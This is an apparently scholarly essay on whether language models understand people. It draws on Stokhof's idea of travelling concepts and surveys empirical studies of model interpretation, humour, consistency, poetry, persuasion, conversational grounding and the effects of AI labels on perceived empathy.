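There may be no definition that settles whether the program understands Alex. Stokhof (2025), in *On Travelling Concepts*, starts from Wittgenstein's view that to understand something is to be able to do something in the right way. What counts as the right way depends partly on the community. We say that a schoolgirl understands calculus if she can do the exercises, but we expect more of an engineer and something different again of a mathematics professor. Similarly, a height that counts as tall for a twelve-year-old counts as short for a basketball player. Stokhof calls understanding a *travelling concept* because it changes a little as people use it in different practices, and none of its forms is the real one.

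If understanding is defined by what a system does and how it is organised, we don't have to look for a special state inside people and ask whether machines have it too. But Stokhof thinks understanding is connected to other abilities, including responding, caring and deciding. His watch reminds him to stand up every hour, even when he is ill and should stay in bed. It responds to the time but can't detect when the reminder is inappropriate.

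Stokhof also thinks that understanding language involves accountability, meaning that speakers are willing and able to justify what they say and answer objections. He doubts that current systems meet the standard we apply to people. People's words are also tied to what they do. If a man says that Amsterdam is in the Netherlands but can't find either on a map, we don't think he knows where Amsterdam is. Stokhof concludes that when we say a chatbot without a body understands language, we are *forking* the concept, so that the word now has two meanings.

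He thinks engineers might undo the fork by giving such systems bodies, but he isn't sure. A program without a body can make a restaurant reservation, and it seems to have done what we do when we phone the restaurant. It can also write to a grieving friend whom we might have hugged without speaking, but it is less clear that it has then done the same thing as us.

Stokhof underestimates how much a model's training text matters to its organisation. He says a model trained on random but grammatical sentences would be the same in structure and function as one trained on real texts. If Beckmann and Queloz are right, the two models would differ, because a network learns to distinguish the Golden Gate Bridge from the Brooklyn Bridge only if doing so helps it predict what comes next, and in random sentences it wouldn't.

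This mistake doesn't affect his main claim that the meaning of "understanding" doesn't determine in advance whether machines can have it. He thinks the outcome depends on whether what they do fits in with our practices. If it does, people will accept them, and the concept will change to fit them.

That seems to make it impossible for everyone to be wrong. People accepted ELIZA as a confidant, and Weizenbaum was surely right that they were mistaken. Stokhof can answer this because he holds that every practice has a point and that nature limits which practices can achieve theirs. If the point of therapy is to enable Alex to face her brother, a program that only soothes her has failed, however many people say it understands her. His answer works less well for friendship, where people disagree about the point.

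Splitting a concept in two is sometimes harmless. We say that a laptop has a memory without expecting it to recall experiences as a person does. Splitting the concept of understanding is riskier, because a person who understands you can usually explain what they said last week and often cares what happens to you. If Alex hears that the program understands her, she may reasonably expect the same of it.

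## What do tests of interpretation and conversation show?

If understanding people takes something that no algorithm has, a machine might misread people as a result. Or it might say everything a good friend would say and still not understand. Tests of what machines say can provide evidence for or against the first possibility, but only indirect evidence about the second.

A researcher could show a model Daniel's message to Ruth, "Don't worry, I only cooked for one", describe the two earlier cancellations, and ask what Daniel meant. A right answer would match what a perceptive friend might say. But Ruth also expects a friend to read the message the same way tomorrow if nothing has changed, and to ask her for details when he doesn't know enough to interpret it.

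### How many people are in a greeting?

Dörpinghaus and Tiemann (2025), in *Do LLMs dream of antique hermeneutics?*, asked whether language models can apply methods of interpretation from philosophy, theology, sociology and literary studies. The test texts were Friedrich Schiller's poem "Ode to Joy", 25 verses from the Acts of the Apostles, part of Kant's essay on enlightenment, and the sentence "Good evening, ladies and gentlemen". The models were ChatGPT-4, Llama 3 70B, Qwen2.5 72B and Mistral 7B, which newer models have since replaced. They asked each model ten times to divide each text into sections and count the people in it. They assumed that a model with a coherent method would give roughly the same answer every time.

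The models' answers varied widely. Qwen divided Schiller's poem into anywhere from 7 to 83 sections. ChatGPT-4 found 21 or 22 sections in the German text of Acts, but between 7 and 10 in the English. Llama counted between 11 and 37 people in Kant's German and between 2 and 7 in the English translation. Dörpinghaus and Tiemann conclude that the models follow surface patterns instead of a method, and they think language models are unlikely ever to manage real interpretation.

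The experiment bears on whether machines can match human behaviour, but it covers only a small part of what interpreters do. Nobody graded the readings or gave the same task to human readers. One pastor might divide the passage from Acts into its three stories and another into a dozen scenes, and both could be good interpreters. A consistent answer can also be wrong. Mistral found no people in the greeting all ten times, although it plainly involves someone giving the greeting and someone receiving it. The difference between languages is a more serious problem, because someone who reads German and English well would not find twice as many episodes in one as in the other.

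With a more elaborate procedure, models can agree closely about literature. In *SAGE* (2026), they scored stories over several rounds, checking their evidence and looking for biases, and two evaluators agreed more than 94 per cent of the time. They might have agreed because both were repeating what critics had written. A second paper on the framework, also called *SAGE*, therefore describes giving a model either the story without its title and author, or the title and author without the story. If a famous story gets the same scores both ways, the model may be repeating what critics have written about the story.

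### Drop the lore

Other researchers do grade the readings. *The LALA Benchmark* (Foster, McGillivray and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 236 questions. Linguists, philosophers and literary scholars wrote the questions and ideal answers, and six of them scored the models' 4,012 responses from 0 to 2.

In one question, someone announces a lot of backstory, and a friend replies, "Drop the lore man." This could mean "tell me everything" or "leave all that out", and a response gets full marks only if it explains both. Another question quotes a speech in which Othello calls Desdemona an "excellent wretch" and asks how it shows his jealousy. A good answer rejects the premise, because Othello doesn't suspect her yet and "wretch" was then a term of affection.

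Base models, which had only learned to continue text, showed almost none of the skills tested. Models with further training did much better, but size made no significant difference. The models were best at logical relations between statements. Even the strongest, which included Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, had trouble with ambiguity, literary style, what words refer to, and questions with misleading assumptions. Those two models were recent but no longer the newest when the results appeared in October 2026. Foster and colleagues think training adds skills piecemeal without producing a general ability to interpret.

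The models did well at logic and badly where a reader has to keep two meanings in mind, which fits the expectation that machines will misread people. But they were graded against an expert's ideal answer, and many fluent speakers would also hear only one meaning in "Drop the lore man." Their improvement after further training also suggests that the weakness comes from how developers have trained them, rather than from a limit on algorithms. Full marks for later models would still be compatible with the view that understanding exists between people, because a scholar can explain Othello's words perfectly without being in conversation with anyone.

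### Metaphors and jokes

Studies of figurative language suggest that a machine can give human-like answers while being organised differently. In *Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models*, Bollepally, Yamauchi and colleagues (2026) asked people and four models, GPT-4 and three smaller ones, to rate 240 sentences from dialogues for sarcasm, humour, emotion, slang and other traits. The models' ratings matched people's well. But people and models differed in which sentences they treated as similar, most of all for idioms and the slang of young adults. GPT-4 was closest to people. In a comparison of three models from Google's Gemma series, including one from 2026, larger models came no closer than smaller ones.

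Both results can be true, because two people might agree about how sarcastic a hundred remarks are while one groups Daniel's message with polite lies and the other groups it with jokes about food. These findings bear on inner organisation less directly than experiments that alter a model's internal activity, because they are based on ratings.

*Surprisal and Metaphor Novelty Judgments* uses a quantity from the model's own calculations instead of its opinions. The surprisal of a word is

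surprisal = −log₂ p

where p is the probability the model gave the word before seeing it. A word with a probability of 1 in 8 has a surprisal of 3, and a word with a probability of 1 in 1,024 has a surprisal of 10. If models registered novelty as people do, a fresh metaphor such as "the arrested water" should have a higher surprisal than a worn one. *Surprisal and Metaphor Novelty Judgments* (2026) reports only moderate correlations with people's judgements. This isn't strange, because a word can be unexpected without being a metaphor, as in "the arrested spoon". People also find it difficult to separate new metaphors from old ones.

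Jokes are a good test for the view that understanding is shared, because only their effect on people makes them funny. *Computational Humor with Multimodal LLMs* (2026), a survey, reports that GPT-4o chose the right caption for a *New Yorker* cartoon 82.3 per cent of the time, compared with 94 per cent for people. Across seven tests of humour, models did well at recognising what was in a picture but fell further behind people at interpreting it. Models that wrote out their reasoning first were not consistently better. Similarly, *Words at Play* (2026) reports that some models matched people at some tasks involving spoken puns but fell well behind at inferring how the pun worked, though the comparison with people used only 60 examples for each task.

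In the party game Cards Against Humanity, players choose the funniest card to complete a sentence. *Cards Against LLMs* (2026) had five models choose in 9,894 rounds and compared their choices with people's. The models agreed modestly with people and much more with one another. Part of this agreement among models came from a tendency to choose cards in certain positions on the list, so a sense of humour of their own can't fully explain it.

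GPT-4o is a model from 2024, so its score does not establish a limit on what models can do. A newer model that chose captions as well as people do would match their behaviour. Defenders of the intersubjective view could still say that getting a joke includes laughing at it with somebody, but they would then have to explain how people get jokes when they read alone.

### Right once or right every time

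A model that reads Daniel correctly on one try may not do so on the next. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) measured this inconsistency with 544 questions that are easy for most people, such as how many of the mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families, each with an original question and three variants that change details such as names or layout without making the task harder. The researchers put every question to 18 models six times, then estimated how often a model gets a question right on a single try and how often it would get all four questions in a family right four times each, for a total of 16 correct answers.

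GPT-6.2 Astra, the best model, was right 97.8 per cent of the time on a single try and got all 16 answers right for 92.4 per cent of the families. The figures for Claude Opus 5.5 were 91.2 and 63.0 per cent. If its mistakes were equally likely on every try, its chance of getting 16 answers right would be

0.912^16 ≈ 0.23

The real figure is much higher because a model's mistakes cluster on particular questions. Across all the models, about half the shortfall came from questions a model always got wrong. The other half came from questions it sometimes got right, so it could answer them, but not reliably.

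The exam doesn't show that people are more consistent than models, because the volunteers answered the original questions only once. They got 90.8 per cent right, which is lower than twelve of the models scored on a single try. The exam also has little to do with understanding people. Only 12 of the 544 questions test implied meaning, and 73 per cent of the wrong answers were mistakes about what a picture shows. It is more relevant that models sometimes answered a familiar riddle instead of the altered one they were given. Someone who knows many stories about cancelled dinners could misread Daniel in the same way.

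Models can be more consistent than people when questions are reworded. *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026) reports that people gave the same answer to reworded questions about values about 85 per cent of the time, a model called Scout about 90 per cent, and eight other models 100 per cent. But Scout contradicted itself more often than people did on a personality questionnaire, agreeing with opposite descriptions of itself about 21 per cent of the time.

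These results concern behaviour, but consistency also matters for standing. If a model's output describes Daniel as hurt on Monday and as joking on Tuesday, with no new information, Ruth cannot hold it to either reading. More reliable models would remove this obstacle, but reliability alone would not give them standing, just as we don't expect a reliable clock to defend the time it shows.

### Poems without names

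Readers often cannot tell a machine's poem from a poet's. For *AI-Generated Poetry Is Indistinguishable from Human-Written Poetry and Is Rated More Favorably* (2024), Brian Porter and Edouard Machery had ChatGPT-3.5 imitate ten famous English-language poets. Each of 1,634 people then read five real poems by one poet and five imitations, and guessed which were which. They were right 46.6 per cent of the time, slightly below the 50 per cent expected by chance.

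In a second experiment, 696 people rated poems for qualities such as beauty and rhythm. Some believed that a person had written the poems, others believed that a machine had, and the rest had no information about the author. Overall, the readers preferred the machine's poems, but they gave lower ratings when they believed a machine was the author, regardless of who had written the poem. Porter and Machery suggest that readers with little experience of poetry like poems they can understand immediately, and mistake the difficulty of a human's poem for a machine's incoherence.

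This explanation makes the result less impressive, since an easy-to-read imitation of T. S. Eliot may please people who don't enjoy Eliot. But experienced readers don't always prefer human writing either. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers*, Tuhin Chakrabarty, Jane Ginsburg and Paramveer Dhillon (2025) asked trained writers and AI models to write passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 award-winning authors. When the models worked only from written instructions, expert readers who didn't know the source strongly preferred the human passages. After the researchers trained a model further on an author's complete works, the experts preferred the model's passages.

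So machines can match good writers' behaviour, at least over short passages. The philosopher Sean Kelly denies that a machine can be an artist, but he could accept both results. He already allowed that machines can imitate artists who set the standard, and neither study tested whether a machine could change that standard.

The lower ratings for poems with an AI label are harder to interpret. Readers who judge the rhythm to be worse because of the label are mistaken, since the rhythm is in the words, but it may be reasonable to find a poem less moving if its effect depends partly on believing that somebody lived through the loss it describes. To separate prejudice from a reasonable response, researchers would need to compare the label's effects on different qualities of the poem, not just on overall liking.

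Machines can also affect how people read. Zhi, Long and colleagues (2026), in *What Does AI Do for Cultural Interpretation?*, randomly assigned 400 people to read three poems with no help, one AI interpretation or three. The readers had to find features such as an unusual word and explain what each contributed to the poem. Those with one interpretation performed better than those without help and enjoyed reading more. Those with three also performed better but did not enjoy it more. Only readers without college courses in the humanities enjoyed the poems more with AI. In a further analysis, people who relied heavily on the AI performed better but enjoyed the poems less, although they may have turned to the AI more because they were enjoying a poem less.

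About half of the readers with access to AI interpretations said they hadn't used them, perhaps because they wanted to work the poem out for themselves. If so, they valued understanding the poem in itself, since readers who wanted only a good interpretation would simply gain from relying heavily on AI. The results leave open whether the AI understood the poems.

### "I understand your perspective"

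Dönmez and Falenska (2025), in *I understand your perspective*, used Habermas's theory of communicative action to study how language models persuade. They collected 13,504 posts on social and political subjects from ChangeMyView, an online forum where people post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and mark the comments that change their minds. The posts all date from before 2016, so no language model could have written the comments. They then had Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and GPT-3.5-turbo, all since replaced by newer models, write one reply to each post.

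Next, they used trained classifiers to look for nine social purposes in the replies, such as sharing knowledge, offering support, pointing out similarities and expressing trust. They took this method from *The language of opinion change on social media*, an earlier study of more than 3.5 million comments. Human comments that had changed someone's mind were more likely than other human comments to share knowledge (the odds were 84 per cent higher) and to point out similarities. The models' replies did both less than these successful comments. But the odds that a model's reply offered support were more than six times as high, and nearly all the models' replies expressed trust, often beginning with a phrase such as "I understand your perspective".

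Dönmez and Falenska also chose 100 posts and, for each, asked three people to compare GPT-3.5-turbo's reply with a human comment that had changed the poster's mind. In 83 per cent of cases, the majority thought the model's reply was more likely to change the poster's mind. The judges were guessing, because the opinions weren't their own, and nobody knows whether the model's replies would have changed the posters' minds.

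The models produced the signs of communicative action more often than people did, but this doesn't show that they engaged in it. Each prompt ended by giving the model one chance to change the poster's view, which told it to aim at success. Habermas calls this strategic action. The classifiers also counted "I understand your perspective" as an expression of trust, whether or not it was sincere. A follower of Habermas would want to know whether the speaker would give way to a better argument, and a single reply cannot show that.

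Such phrases probably help persuade people, whoever uses them. *Change My View* (Freeborn, Alikani and Sicilia, 2026) examined 3,051 debates from the same forum and found that people were more likely to change their minds when the other side made concessions and showed empathy, and less likely when it challenged them directly. A person may write the same concession out of respect or as a tactic.

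Persuading people also doesn't require a good grasp of the argument. In *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs*, de Wynter and Yuan (2026) studied informal debates between people and language models. The models debated coherently and changed the beliefs of participants and audiences. But when the researchers tested the models on these same debates, the models could not show that they grasped how good an argument was or whether it had supporting premises. According to Habermas, a speaker who cannot judge the reasons for a claim doesn't fully understand it. On his account, the test results are therefore behavioural evidence against these models' understanding. This objection would not apply to a model that could judge the arguments as well as it made them. People also judged the arguments more critically when they knew or suspected that AI was involved.

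### Checking, repairing and agreeing on words

People in conversation keep checking that they understand each other. If Ruth told a friend, "He did it again", the friend would probably ask what Daniel had done. Psychologists call this checking *grounding*, because it builds the common ground that the rest of the conversation relies on.

Omar Shaikh, Kristina Gligorić and colleagues (2024), in *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, compared people and models at the same points in real conversations, including lessons and talks with someone in distress. They looked for acknowledgements, follow-up questions and questions that clarify what the other person means. On average, the models' replies were 77.5 per cent less likely than people's to contain any of these. Training on people's preferences seemed partly responsible, perhaps because raters prefer complete answers over questions.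 Shaikh and other colleagues (2025), in *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, examined records of people using AI assistants. The assistants were three times less likely than people to ask for clarification and sixteen times less likely to make follow-up requests, and early misunderstandings predicted later breakdowns.

These findings matter more to the intersubjective view than reading-test scores do, because people check and repair their understanding with each other. But the findings concern models from 2023 and 2024, and developers could reward a model for asking good questions. An argument that relied on this failure would no longer hold once models began to ask. A cautious defender of the view would instead say that Ruth's friend asks because he wants to know, and that a model can ask the same question without wanting anything.

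Conversation partners also develop their own shorthand. When two people repeatedly identify the same abstract drawings, one may start by describing "the person skating with both arms out in front", and after a few rounds both just say "the skater". In *Talk Less, Interact Better*, Yilun Hua and Yoav Artzi (2024) tested whether several models that could process images, including GPT-4, would do the same. Some of the models could follow a partner's shorter descriptions, but none shortened its own without special instructions. The models are now old, and the result concerns only their behaviour.

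Models can nonetheless form conventions with one another. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ariel Flint Ashery and colleagues (2025) had groups of models play a naming game. In each round, two models chose a name from a list without knowing the other's choice. They gained points if the names matched and lost points if they didn't, and each could see only a record of its own recent rounds. The whole group settled on one name without being told to agree. Groups also developed preferences that models did not have when tested alone, and a small minority that always used another name could sometimes get the rest to adopt it.

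This matches something that human communities do, and it happened without a person choosing the convention. But the researchers wrote the scoring rule that penalized models for using the wrong name. If Leo started calling chanterelles "skaters", Ines would tell him that he was wrong and might ask him to explain himself. Researchers could test whether models can hold one another to a convention by letting them decide how to respond to a member that breaks it, and seeing whether they accept good excuses. Even then, someone who thinks standing depends on human practices could deny that the models have it.

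### The same words with a different label

Ruth would feel differently about Daniel's message if she learned that a model had sent it. Several experiments have measured this kind of change while keeping the words the same.

In *AI Can Help People Feel Heard, but an AI Label Diminishes This Impact* (2024), Yidan Yin, Nan Jia and Cheryl Wakslak had people describe a difficult situation and then gave them a reply. The reply came from a person or an AI system and was labelled as one or the other, sometimes falsely. The AI's replies made people feel more heard than the human replies did, and the AI was better at detecting their emotions. But people felt less heard when they believed a reply came from AI.

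Matan Rubin and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the Value of Perceived Human Versus AI-Generated Empathy*, ran nine studies with 6,282 participants. AI wrote the replies, but participants who believed a person had written theirs found them more empathic and supportive, and felt better after reading them, than participants who knew the source. The difference came mainly from replies that emphasised sharing the participant's feelings and caring about them. Participants who suspected that a human writer had used AI also found the reply less empathic. When participants wanted emotional engagement, they consistently chose a human over AI.

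In these experiments, the AI matched human behaviour or did better. The label's effect concerns the speaker's standing, since the words were the same and only the supposed speaker differed. Someone who thinks understanding exists between people can therefore accept the AI's high scores and cite the label's effect as evidence that people want something words alone cannot give them.

However, this evidence is weaker than it looks. People may distrust AI because it is unfamiliar, and the effect could fade as they get used to it. The experiments also found that people felt understood when they wrongly believed that a person had written to them, although on the intersubjective view nobody had understood them. Their feelings are evidence that they wanted to be understood, but not of whether they were.

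### Tests that leave room for disagreement

Most of these experiments compare a single reply from a model with a fixed standard. In *Computational hermeneutics*, Kommers and colleagues argue that this is the wrong way to test systems that produce letters, songs and conversations. They say that meaning depends on the situation, that several readings can be valid, and that readings often conflict in ways that should not be resolved. A model that preserved a poem's ambiguity would score worse on a test that treats disagreement as noise.

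They propose three changes:

- Tests should be repeated exchanges, because an interpreter moves back and forth between the part and the whole. After a model interprets Daniel's message, Ruth might add that he has just sent a picture of two plates. The test would be what the model does with this.
- Tests should include people. Researchers would find out whether Ruth understands Daniel better after talking to the model, and whether she has become too dependent on it, as well as whether the model's own answer was good.
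- Tests should measure the cultural context. Where Daniel comes from, a remark about cooking for one might be an ordinary joke, so researchers need judgements from people who live there.

Kommers and colleagues point to tests that already do some of this. One study found that people saw a model's behaviour as building a relationship only after several turns of conversation, which a single-question test would have missed. Another collected over 10,000 judgements from people about what their own cultures expect.

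By these standards, the study of poetry readers does well at including people, and the grounding studies do well at looking at whole conversations. The counts of sections in Acts do poorly because they treat any difference between readings as a failure.

A test with no single right answer still needs a way to recognise wrong ones. *From annotation to reasoning* (2026) suggests that literary scholars write several good example answers to each question and that graders check any unexpected reading against the text. The test could also include a passage that supports one reading until a later scene challenges it, to see whether the model revises its reading. Mira tested her reading of Hale's card this way.

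Kommers and colleagues also say that generative systems "do" interpretation, though not as people do. They describe the attention mechanism in a transformer as the hermeneutic circle in action, because it relates each token to the whole text and back again. This comparison overstates the similarity. Mira went round the circle because one reading didn't fit, whereas a transformer relates tokens to one another in the same way whether or not the resulting interpretation fits. Researchers would learn more from better tests of this kind about behaviour and about what people and machines can do together. To find out how a model reaches its readings, they would still have to examine its internal workings.

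### What would count against the intersubjective view?

Some defenders of the view predict that machines will sooner or later misunderstand people in ways that a friend would not. Suppose Ruth and a few hundred others wrote to a model for a year, corrected it when it was wrong, and let it challenge them. The prediction would fail if independent judges read all the letters and found no more misunderstandings than in letters between friends. No experiment so far comes close to this, since most last only minutes. But these defenders should worry, because models have already improved at many tasks that people once expected them to fail.

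Other defenders say that a machine could write a year of perfect letters and still lack the standing of a partner. High scores cannot refute this view, just as no exam result makes someone a judge. It would be open to challenge if people who knew exactly what they were dealing with came to hold a machine to its promises, accept its apologies, and think on reflection that they were right to do so. Acceptance alone would not be enough, since people accepted ELIZA too. The arrangement would have to keep working after people learned how the machine was built and after it had let some of them down.

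This kind of defender also believes that standing is part of understanding, rather than something else we want from people who understand us. An experiment with labels could test whether people think this way. Researchers would show Ruth a reply to a message about her quarrel with Daniel and ask her to rate separately how well the writer grasped the situation and how much the writer cared. Later they would tell her that the writer was a machine. She would be treating standing as separate from understanding if she then lowered only her rating for caring, and as part of it if she also lowered her rating for grasping the situation, though she could find nothing wrong with the reply. Rubin and colleagues' finding that the label matters most for replies about feelings and care suggests that people would lower only the rating for caring, but they didn't design their studies to test this.

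Even a clear result would show only how people use the word "understand", and they could be confused about it. Still, defenders often appeal to ordinary experience, such as what it is like when a friend understands us, so they cannot ignore evidence about that experience. If no result could persuade a defender, she would be recommending that we keep the word "understanding" for those we can hold to account, rather than predicting anything about machines or people. She would then need to say what we would lose by using the word more widely.
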